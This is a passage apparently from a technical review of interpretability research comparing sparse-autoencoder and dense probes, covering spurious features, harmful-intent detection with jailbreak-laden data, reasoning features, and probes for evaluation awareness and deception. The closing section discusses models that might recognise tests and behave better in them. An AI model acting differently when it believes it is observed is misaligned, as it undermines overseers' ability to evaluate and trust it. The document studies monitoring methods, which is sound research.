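The probes in these comparisons used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for sparse probes with maximum pooling, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on a sample of their datasets. Sparse probes beat the last-token baselines on 2.2% of the datasets when limited to the last token, and on 19.6% with maximum pooling.

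Much of this gain came from giving the sparse probe access to more tokens than its competitor. To make the comparison fairer, Kantamneni and colleagues built a dense probe that also uses the whole text. Its score is

score = Σₜ αₜ (v · xₜ), with αₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t. Training sets both vectors: q determines how much each token counts, and v is the probe's weight vector. When both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the sparse probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

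These percentages rest on few datasets. The paper describes the sample as 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore probably a difference of five datasets. Individual AUCs show where each type of probe does well:

| Task | Dense, last token | Dense, attention pooling | Best sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|
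| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.805 |
| Two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.867 | 0.823 |
| Second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.807 |

On the happiness task, sparse probes beat the last-token dense probe by 0.066, but a dense probe with attention pooling achieves nearly all of that gain. Comparing sparse probes with only the last-token probe would therefore overstate the benefit of sparse features. On the two tasks about the relation between sentences, sparse probes do worse than both dense probes.

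Bricken and colleagues pooled the activations for their dense baseline by taking the maximum of each coordinate separately across tokens, which works poorly. For example, if a text has two tokens with activations (3, −2) and (−2, 3), and the probe's weights are (1, 1), each token's score is 1. The coordinate maxima are (3, 3), which give a score of 6, although neither token has an activation close to (3, 3). This is less of a problem for sparse features, because each is meant to represent something by itself and is zero on most tokens.

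### What the best single features detect

A high AUC can have very different causes, as the best single features in the study show. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues tried each of the 128 features with the largest difference in means as a one-feature probe, and had GPT-4o label the best one. The labels in this selection are shortened:

| Task | Label of the best feature | AUC |
|---|---|---|
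| Athlete plays basketball | basketball teams and players | 0.943 |
| Historical figure is male | female individuals | 0.892 |
| News article is fake | conspiracy theories and secretive organizations | 0.968 |
| Question is about causality | questions beginning with "Why?" | 0.947 |
| Place is in Italy | names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| Headline dates from Obama's presidency | strings of numbers | 0.782 |
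| Text is by ChatGPT | statistical or numerical data | 0.816 |
| Article belongs to a given news topic (three tasks) | mathematical or programming notation | 0.988–0.991 |

The feature for female individuals predicts "is male" through a negative weight. Because it is the only feature in the probe, it can't be a suppressor, so the negative weight means that the person is probably not male when the feature fires. When the feature doesn't fire, that is good evidence of a man, but only because every example in the dataset names a historical figure. The feature also wouldn't fire on a text about a river, and the probe would give that text the same score as a man's name.

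Some features detect something close to the target but narrower or broader. Conspiracy theories are common in that collection's fake news, but a false story about a football transfer would probably not activate the conspiracy-theory feature. Kantamneni and colleagues list the "Why?" feature as possibly spurious. Whether it is depends on the task, since the word "why" is close to a definition of the class when sorting questions by type, but only a surface cue when the feature is used as evidence that the model represents causation.

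Kantamneni and colleagues infer from an AUC of 0.989 that the mislabelled Italy feature fires on Italian concepts. That AUC can show that the label is wrong, but it doesn't establish the right one. The feature might instead fire on Italian-looking spelling, which would separate the place names about as well and might also explain why the label mentions names.

The feature labelled as mathematical notation seems to track text length, and it separates short texts from long ones with an AUC of 1.000 on a task about length. It can pick out three news topics only if the classes in that collection differ in length or something closely tied to it. The number-string feature has no obvious connection to Obama's presidency. Kantamneni and colleagues consider it spurious but don't identify what in the headlines activates it.

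They did trace the cause for the ChatGPT task. Despite its label, the feature fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and a last-token probe reads the activation at exactly that point. For a feature that is either on or off,

AUC = ½ + (r − q) / 2

where r is the share of positive examples on which it fires and q the share of negative ones. An AUC of 0.82 then needs a gap of 64 percentage points, for instance firing on 74% of AI texts and 10% of human ones. A difference in how someone formatted the files could produce such a gap.

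The dense probe had the same weakness. It reached 0.975 on this dataset, but when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over more than 2.5 million tokens of unrelated text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. So finding the flaw didn't require an SAE, though Kantamneni and Engels add in the post that existing tools such as Neuronpedia made it considerably easier with sparse features. They also expect that checking a dense probe this way will fail when the cue is only the second or third most important thing the probe uses.

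### When the labels or the language change

A feature's output can differ from a label because the label is wrong. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature appears to fire on ungrammatical sentences and reaches an AUC of 0.76. It also fired on some sentences labelled grammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with the labels 13% of the time.

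The single feature, a 128-feature probe and the dense probe were about equally accurate overall when scored against the new verdicts. On the sentences where the verdict contradicted the label, the single feature did best and the dense probe worst. This could mean that a single feature is less able to fit errors in the training labels.

But some of the new labels look wrong. The feature and the language models both classified "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as ungrammatical, though it is correct English with the verb phrase moved forward for emphasis. The feature may respond to unusual word order rather than to grammatical errors. If so, it would score well against labels from language models that make the same mistake.

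Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on texts that differed systematically from the training texts. They used eight tasks, each with 300 altered test examples. For some tasks they translated the text, and for others they changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Dense logistic regression often transferred better than the sparse probe.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms or parlors", had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the feature was less active on every translation than on the English version, and inactive on the French. The English test alone could not show whether the feature represented a kind of room or just the English words "living room".

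To test whether irrelevant features were also hurting the probe, they took the eight features with the largest difference in means and had OpenAI's o1 model rank the features' labels by relevance. Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC on changed text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. For a third task, the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether pruning helped. The two gains are small compared with a drop of 0.35, so most of the loss came from the relevant feature failing to generalise.

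The labels were also an imperfect guide to which features would transfer. O1 ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, but that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on French text, at 0.648. With 300 sentences, the chance error in such an AUC is around 0.03, so its lead over the living-room feature is too small to be meaningful. Still, its label doesn't explain why it did as well as the living-room feature.

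### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a similar comparison on a safety-relevant task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect requests with harmful intent. A request counted as harmful even if the model complied with it, so the label didn't just indicate whether the model refused.

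The 4,046 training examples came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests included added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. Others included added instructions that made the request innocuous, such as asking how many words it contained. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions, such as asking for synonyms. A probe that had learned only the wording of the training jailbreaks should have failed on this test.

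The dense probe was almost perfect even on the shifted test data. Sparse probes with five or more features were close to perfect on data like the training set but did worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations helped, especially for single features, but didn't close the gap with the dense probe. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction was only slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. The features together therefore kept most of the information, which suggests that much of the sparse probes' lost accuracy came from using only a few features.

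SAEs did help the team find an error in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The dense probe also benefited from this cleaning, so its near-perfect score partly depends on a correction that the sparse features prompted.

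The team gives several possible reasons for the negative result. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the dense probe combines many related properties and the SAE has no single feature for it. Or the model may represent harmful intent, but the SAE may have failed to learn it. Citing their own results, those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and other studies, they concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and shifted their work to other methods.

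Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few reasonable concepts, and that this is not a claim about SAEs. He thinks a sparse probe might not generalise much better than a dense one even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable features. He would consider the test fairer if people used their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. One of the team replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs, whatever its cause, because detecting harmful intent is a task SAEs should help with.

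Both points seem right. The gap matters to someone choosing a monitor, but it doesn't measure how many of the SAE's features are meaningful. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of the test Marks prefers in their pruning experiment, using o1 instead of a person, and found modest gains.

### Comparisons that favour sparse features

OpenAI's comparison gave more favourable results for sparse probes. Tillman and Mossing probed a version of GPT-4o on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, predicting whether the model's answers to factual questions were correct, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Maximum-pooled sparse probes generally beat dense probes on the last token. With enough training data, probes using only ten features were competitive at detecting harassment.

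Film reviews were the exception when training data was limited. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already summarises a review's sentiment, so pooling over the other tokens mainly adds noise. Sparse probes did better on these reviews when they also used only the last token.

The same doubt applies to this advantage as to the 19.6% win rate, because the sparse probe uses every token and the dense probe uses only the last. Tillman and Mossing also tried mean and maximum pooling of the dense activations, and neither was a good substitute, but they did not try attention pooling. Their results support using pooled sparse probes over simple dense ones but do not show how much of the gain comes from the sparse features.

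Tillman and Mossing also tested prompted probing, another way of gathering information at the last token. The researcher adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and fits a dense probe to the activation at the end of the question. This method needed the least training data and generalised well, but it requires running the model again on the passage. They therefore recommend it when the extra computation is acceptable and sparse probes when it isn't. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat all of these methods on the moderation tasks.

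Sparse probes trained only on English passages did worse on other languages than last-token dense probes that performed equally well in English. Features tied to English words, like the one for "living room", would produce this pattern, although Tillman and Mossing didn't check individual features for it. When they trained on single messages and tested on longer conversations, the methods performed more similarly.

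Pooling also makes a large difference without an SAE. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used one dense direction per concept, scored each token by its dot product with that direction, and counted the concept as present if any token scored above a high threshold. On a collection of texts labelled for emotions, this method gave an F1 of 0.45 with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, compared with 0.21 for the last token and 0.28 for the mean over tokens. Across three text collections, it beat the next best method by 9 to 12 points.

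Most tokens in a passage that expresses a concept have unremarkable scores, and a few have very high ones. Goldberg and colleagues derive a possible reason from a simplified attention head that both selects tokens and writes its output along the concept's direction. The difference between two tokens' scores then grows at each layer by a factor of

1 + λγV

where λ and γ measure the strength of the head's effect and V is an average variance of the scores, weighted by attention. If the weighted scores are skewed upwards, differences among the highest scores grow fastest. The derivation ignores the rest of the network, though an extension allows for limited noise.

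Their method combines the coordinates into one score before taking the maximum, which avoids the problem in the two-token example above. A poor result at the last token is weak evidence that information is absent. In the emotion texts, the same model's activations contained much more usable information at other tokens.

### From accuracy to a property

A high AUC on new texts shows that a probe can recover the label, but not which property it uses. Suppose a test set has 500 angry and 500 calm texts, and exclamation marks appear in 95% of the angry ones and 5% of the calm ones. A feature that detects only exclamation marks would have an AUC of 0.95, the same as a feature that detects anger but misses 5% of the angry texts and fires on 5% of the calm ones.

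Only the 50 texts out of 1,000 where punctuation and anger disagree could distinguish the two features. More test data of the same kind would make both AUCs more precise but would not move them apart. In a new collection where exclamation marks are equally common in angry and calm texts, the punctuation feature's AUC would drop to 0.5, while the anger feature's could stay at 0.95.

Sparse and dense probes for harmful intent performed almost equally well on familiar data but differently on shifted data, so they must have relied on at least partly different properties. Results on the familiar data alone could not reveal this difference. Passing a shifted test rules out reliance only on the cues that the shift disrupts. The dense probe succeeded on the shifted data, so it probably did not depend on the training jailbreaks, but the harmful requests in both sets came from benchmarks written to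 test model safety and may share a style that real harmful requests lack.

Researchers can check whether a probe relies on a suspected cue by measuring its accuracy with the cue held constant. On the ChatGPT task, they could compute the AUC only among texts that end in a full stop. The punctuation feature's AUC should then fall towards 0.5. If the dense probe's AUC, originally 0.975, stayed above 0.5, the probe would have to be using something other than the ending.

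## Experiments that separate a concept from its usual wording

Texts that contain a concept without its usual cue, or the cue without the concept, are rare in most collections, but researchers can write them. For example, a reasoner backtracks by dropping one approach and trying another, often after the word "wait". *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sentence that backtracks without the cue, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and one that has the cue but no backtracking, "Please wait by the entrance".

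A two-sided test checks that the feature stays inactive on text that contains the cue without the concept, and that it activates on text that expresses the concept in different words. The living-room feature failed the second check because it did not activate on French sentences. Either check alone fails to distinguish some features, as the table shows for four idealised features that are either on or off.

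| What the feature responds to | Concept and cue | Concept only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cue | on | off | on | off |
| the concept | on | on | off | off |
| either one | on | on | on | off |
| the two together | on | off | off | off |

An ordinary test set consists mostly of texts from the first and last columns, where all four features behave identically.

The same test can be applied to a whole probe. The invented anger probe fails on text that has the cues but no anger, since it gave a cheerful birthday message the same margin as an abusive complaint. It also misses the anger in "I have asked four times for my deposit and won't ask a fifth", which contains no insult, exclamation mark or polite closing and so gets a margin of −0.8, the same as the bus timetable.

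### Candidates for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues applied both sides of the test to features that seem to detect reasoning. Their procedure in effect requires a genuine reasoning feature to fire more strongly on reasoning than on other text. The feature should also stay low on non-reasoning text that uses wording typical of reasoning, and keep firing when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its content.

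The researchers used the first requirement to select candidate features. The reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, which has model-written solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which has about 6,000 questions on varied subjects with step-by-step answers. The non-reasoning texts came from the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books and other writing. For each comparison, the researchers took 1,000 texts of each kind, cut them to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. Each feature also needed a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6, and a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

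The researchers repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of seven model layers with each of the two reasoning collections. Six more cover three other models, and the last two use AUC or firing frequency instead of d to rank the features. In the main configurations, the average d of the selected features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. Individual features were still weak detectors, since the top 100 by AUC averaged only 0.667.

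### Injecting words into ordinary text

For the second requirement, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate feature had its highest average values. They inserted three of the top ten tokens, less than 5% of a 64-token text, into each of 500 non-reasoning texts, and compared the feature's maximum on these with its maximum on 500 untouched texts. They also inserted common two- and three-token sequences. They used eight insertion methods in total and took each feature's result from the method with the largest effect.

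They again used Cohen's d to measure this effect, now comparing injected with untouched texts. They call a feature token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it is from 0.2 to 0.5. They call features context-dependent if the effect is smaller or not statistically significant. The table gives the share of features in each category for some of the configurations and for the 14 main ones combined.

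| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | 0.8 or more | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | s1K-1.1 | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | s1K-1.1 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | s1K-1.1 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |
| All 14 main configurations | both | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |

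The abstract reports that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to injected tokens across the 22 configurations. That range matches the 14 main configurations, but the range for all 22 is slightly wider, from 43% to 96%.

In the one configuration with a breakdown by method, the crudest method, putting the tokens at the start of the text, had the largest effect for 69.7% of features. Preserving the tokens' usual neighbours seldom helped.

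The tokens a feature fires on would not have predicted these results. Ma and colleagues also measured the share of each feature's total activation that fell on its 30 strongest tokens. The lowest average was 40%, for layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B on s1K-1.1, which suggests that those features depend little on particular words. Yet injection had a very large average effect there (d = 1.40). The highest average was 71%, for layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B on General Inquiry, where the average effect was only 0.70.

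### How much a response to injected words shows

A d of 0.2 is a low threshold. If the values were normally distributed, an injected text would score higher than an untouched one only about 56% of the time. The differences that made these features candidates were much larger, from 0.7 to 1.0. A d of 0.2 is still unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 texts in each group it is about three standard errors, and choosing the best of eight methods doesn't inflate the result enough to change that. But when a weakly token-driven feature responds to reasoning text, most of that response may come from something other than the injected tokens.

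Moving the cut-off to 0.5 lowers the share of features that respond from 74% to 56% in the main configurations combined. For Gemma-2-2B on General Inquiry, the share drops from 43% to 8%. The result is therefore robust for the Gemma 3 models on mathematics, where most of the effects are large, but it depends heavily on the cut-off for the Gemma 2 models.

Activation levels from Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 are ambiguous in the same way. The mean across the candidates was 417 on untouched text, 550 on injected text and 558 on reasoning text, so injection seems to reproduce nearly the whole difference between untouched and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure injection reproduces only about a third of the difference. A few very large activations probably account for much of the mean.

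Taking the maximum over tokens also makes the test easier to fail, because one inserted token that strongly activates the feature is enough to raise a text's value, no matter how little the other 63 tokens resemble reasoning.

A more basic limit of the design is that only context-dependent features went on to the paraphrase stage, so 1,036 of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations were tested only on the cue without the concept. That test can't distinguish a feature that responds only to the cue from one that responds to either the cue or the concept. For example, a feature might average 10 on reasoning that contains "wait", 8 on reasoning without it, 4 on other text with it and 0 on other text without it. Injecting the word raises the feature's value, so it may well count as token-driven. But the feature is twice as high on reasoning without the word as on other text with it, and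 most of its response reflects the concept.

Some response to the cue may be appropriate. Words that usually open a chain of reasoning are evidence that reasoning will follow, and representing that expectation can help a model predict the next token. But someone who uses the feature to decide whether reasoning is present still needs to know that the words alone can trigger it.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

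The second stage covered 248 of the 364 context-dependent features in the main configurations. Where a configuration had more than 20 such features, the researchers sampled 20. For each feature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature, and hypothesized what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote five non-reasoning texts with that pattern and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts that kept the content but changed the vocabulary and sentence structure.

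A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample only if the feature rose above half its highest value on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted only if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that value. Gemini could revise its hypothesis and try again for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three counterexamples of each kind. It then gave the final verdict on the feature.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. Another 126 tests across the eight other configurations had the same outcome, though some may involve features already tested under another ranking.

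Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B tracks wording rather than the concept. It activates on the word "I" in "First, I need to", with a value of about 677 whether the rest of the sentence is about analysing a problem or wiping a table. It does not activate on a paraphrase without that phrase that adds Olivia's seven marbles to the two she found. Several of the other 19 features documented for this configuration respond to similar planning phrases.

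Such counterexamples were easy to find. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and the median is two. So for a typical feature in that group, at least three of about ten attempts succeeded on each side.

However, some of the texts are doubtful tests of reasoning. In one supposed non-reasoning text, the writer works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. That is practical reasoning by most people's standards, so a reasoning feature ought to activate on it. Conversely, some paraphrases lose the reasoning in the original. In one original, the writer considers how to answer a question about recent progress in AI, but the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature that represents deliberation should stop activating.

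Other counterexamples are fair tests. One feature fired strongly on a text but not on a paraphrase of it, a first-person explanation of how to borrow when subtracting 27 from 100. But because one language model wrote the hypotheses, the counterexamples and the verdicts, independent raters would need to check which texts contain reasoning before anyone could say how many features failed a fair test.

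The search also shows only that errors exist, not how common they are. A spam filter with 99% accuracy would fail the same test if an adversary could write three spam messages that it let through and three legitimate ones that it blocked. For a monitor, it is more useful to know how often the feature fires on ordinary text that contains the cue but not the concept, and how often it misses the concept in text that nobody designed to fool it. Running the same procedure on a feature for an uncontroversial concept, such as basketball, would help show how strict the procedure is.

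Comparing the two reasoning collections supports the sceptical reading without relying on Gemini's judgment. A feature for reasoning in general should be among the top candidates on both collections. In the six Gemma 3 layers tested, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features on one collection were also in the top 100 on the other. That overlap is far larger than chance would give, but most candidates must depend on something particular to one collection. Both selections used the Pile as the contrast set, so the overlap may partly reflect traits that separate model-written explanations from web text, such as first-person planning.

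### Why a sparsity penalty can favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect features of this kind. They write the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears with the same strength a every time. The rest, b g, is the part of reasoning that varies from text to text. It is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of b². The dictionary already has a feature for each of the k directions, and all of them are at right angles.

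The sparse code z minimises

‖h − Σ zᵢ vᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Because the directions are at right angles, the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each one. If xᵢ is the activation's component along direction i, the best zᵢ is xᵢ moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if xᵢ is smaller than λ/2 in magnitude. The cue's value is therefore a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2.

The varying part has the same total size however many directions it occupies, so each component gets smaller as the number of directions grows. Its standard deviation is b/√(k − 1), and once that is well below λ/2, nearly every component becomes zero. The theorem bounds what is left. The expected squared length of the retained part is at most

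b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For a fixed penalty, the bound shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a value of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length, in every case. The exact expression from the proof gives these values for the varying part:

| Directions in the varying part | Standard deviation along each | Share of squared length kept |
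|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% |

The cue and the varying part start out equally large, but with 100 directions the code keeps almost nothing except the cue. This loss occurs even with an ideal dictionary, whereas absorption depends on which features the SAE learns.

A second theorem covers TopK codes. The share of the varying part that K active features can recover is at most

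K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

This result is much weaker at realistic sizes. With 64 active features and 1,000 directions, the bound is about 110%, which rules out nothing, and the 64 largest components would hold about a third of the squared length. The share becomes small only if the variation occupies far more directions than the code has active features.

The model is idealised. Real SAE features aren't at right angles to each other, they can't take negative values, and training determines their directions. Real variation is also unlikely to be spread evenly, and any direction with a large share of it could survive the penalty. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and say it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

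The model's most important assumption is that the varying part averages to zero, so reasoning itself has no direction that all reasoning texts share. If reasoning instead added a fixed component of size c along a direction v₀, whatever the wording, the penalty would reduce that component to c − λ/2, the same reduction it applies to the cue. The theorem therefore shows that sparse codes keep stable components and lose diffuse ones, but experiments are needed to determine whether the wording or the concept is the stable part.

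### Features that are useful without being genuine

Some researchers cite the effects of amplifying a feature as evidence that it represents reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that amplifying their features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and lengthened reasoning traces by 20.5%. They also report that the features are present only in models with reasoning capabilities.

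Ma and colleagues reply that such effects don't distinguish a reasoning feature from a word detector. Amplifying a feature for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait", and the model may then check its work because it already tended to do so after writing that word. They also cite earlier work in which simple changes to a model's output tokens improved benchmark scores considerably.

For one of the models, a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they used an SAE from Galichin and colleagues. Injected tokens affected 77% of the candidate features on s1K-1.1 and 59% on General Inquiry, and none of the 40 features in the second stage qualified. But selecting features by Cohen's d may not pick out the ones whose effects Galichin and colleagues reported, so this isn't a direct test of their claim.

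The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues adds little evidence. They amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B by adding twice each feature's highest observed value, and they describe the results as minimal changes or degradations. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are not minimal, and such a large intervention may simply have disrupted the model.

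A feature tied to particular words can still be useful. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts from features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. Using them to redirect models from wrong reasoning paths improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. A definition that requires features to be independent of wording would exclude many of these useful features. This objection matters less when someone uses a feature as evidence that a concept is present, because a feature that detects words can steer a model well and still activate when the concept is absent.

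Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to whether single features, chosen by contrasting two collections of text, each represent reasoning and nothing else. They do not rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or information about reasoning that is spread over many features. They accept that wording is part of how people express reasoning, and they recommend treating such contrasts as a source of hypotheses to test.

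### Sorting features into surface and semantic

Reasoning may be an unusually hard case. To estimate how common meaningful features are in SAEs generally, Wang and colleagues sampled features at random instead of selecting them for a concept. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and sampled 1,000 features from each. For every feature, a blinded judge read ten strongly activating passages from different documents. The feature passed if at least six passages shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the activations.

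In a standard SAE, which encodes one token at a time, 17.2% of the features passed. In another token-level SAE, trained to give neighbouring tokens similar codes, 16.8% passed. In an SAE that encodes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% passed. Sampling error is about two or three percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between these token-level SAEs and the passage-level one.

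The other 83% of token-level features aren't necessarily surface detectors, because a feature also fails if the judge can't identify anything its ten passages have in common. The pass rate doesn't separate these two kinds of failure. Some features that passed may respond to wording or unrelated content when they fire weakly, since the judge saw only strong activations. The rate also doesn't apply to a probe, because a researcher picks features for their relation to a label, and that selection may include a larger or smaller share of surface features than a random draw.

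Wang and colleagues also tested reasoning features on passages rewritten to remove either the cue words or the reasoning, citing work by Ma and colleagues as a motivation. They chose one feature per SAE for each of five relations (causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction) and fixed its threshold before the test. With the cue words removed, the passage SAE's backtracking feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

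The summary score averages two rates: how often a feature fires on reasoning without cues, and how often it stays inactive on cues without reasoning. A feature that never fires would therefore score 50%. Both token-level SAEs fell below this baseline, with the usual one scoring 46.6% and the other 25.9%. Three versions of an SAE trained both to reconstruct a passage's average activation and to predict that of a neighbouring passage scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, modestly above the baseline.

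These results support the suspicion about token-level features, but they also suggest that the problem is partly what the SAE encodes and not sparsity itself. They come from one layer of one model, and the test is less strict than the search for counterexamples. A feature that detects 66% of reworded backtracking misses about a third of it, which would produce many more than the three false negatives that the stricter test requires.

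Token-level features can carry more information together than individually. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a passage's whole sparse code to find another passage from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages shared at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. With the better token-level SAE, the right passage ranked in the top five 64.1% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance. Shared words explain little of this result, though shared style or formatting may explain part of it.

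A margin combines many features, whereas Ma and colleagues built their counterexamples against one feature at a time. A paraphrase that stops one feature from activating may leave others active, so a sum of 16 imperfect features could pass a test that each of them fails. But if all 16 respond to variants of "First, I need to", the sum will fail in the same way they do. A researcher can test for this by computing the whole probe's margin on texts that contain the cue without the concept and on texts that contain the concept without the cue, as others have done with dense probes for deception and for a model's awareness that it is being tested.

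## Tests of probes for evaluation awareness and deception

Researchers want probes that detect evaluation awareness and deception because a model's text may not reveal them. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and a model that recognises tests could behave better in them than it does elsewhere. Both concepts are hard to label. The right label for evaluation awareness depends on why someone sent a prompt, and the right label for deception depends on whether a model's statement contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Researchers usually label something easier to observe, counting benchmark prompts as evaluation, chat logs as ordinary use, and answers that follow an instruction to lie as deceptive. A probe can then learn surface cues in the benchmarks or instructions instead of the concept. Most tests for this problem use dense probes, but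 a sparse probe fitted to the same labels could also learn those cues.

### Evaluation context and benchmark format

Benchmark prompts often have a rigid layout, such as a question with four lettered options, which is rare in chat messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context (evaluation or ordinary) and format (benchmark or casual) separately in a two-by-two design. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which contain exam-style questions and maths problems. The ordinary prompts in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, sampled to match the benchmark prompts in length.

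Devbunova filled the cell for ordinary prompts in benchmark format by having a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For the cell with evaluation prompts in casual format, the study used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only the benchmark questions and the casual ShareGPT messages. Devbunova trained a second probe, the paired probe, on all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as evaluation.

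| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | casual | 0% | 100% |
| ShareGPT messages | ordinary | casual | 0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT messages, rewritten | ordinary | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the four cells weighted equally, the standard probe's output matched the context 51% of the time and the format 98% of the time. The results were almost the same at every reported layer. When the language model rewrote ShareGPT messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The probe therefore seems to depend on the template rather than formal language.

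Small faults in the rewriting could change the result considerably. When some of the rewritten questions accidentally included answers, the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice prompts as evaluation. Removing them raised the figure to 94–95%.

The experiment shows that the probe tracks format, but not that the model failed to infer anything about evaluation. Four lettered options are good evidence of a test, so a model might reasonably take a rewritten ShareGPT message for one. A probe for evaluation awareness should then fire on that message, even though it is labeled by its source as an ordinary request. The MuTual prompt is labeled as a test, but it contains only the opening line of a dialogue, which gives little indication of one, so 0% may be the better answer there.

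Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. Its 100% score on MuTual casts doubt on this, because MuTual's lines contain so little evidence of a test. The probe may instead have learned to recognise MuTual. Its training and test prompts came from the same collections, so recognising the collection was enough to do well. Both ordinary cells came from ShareGPT, so the probe could also have identified their messages by topic, even after rewriting.

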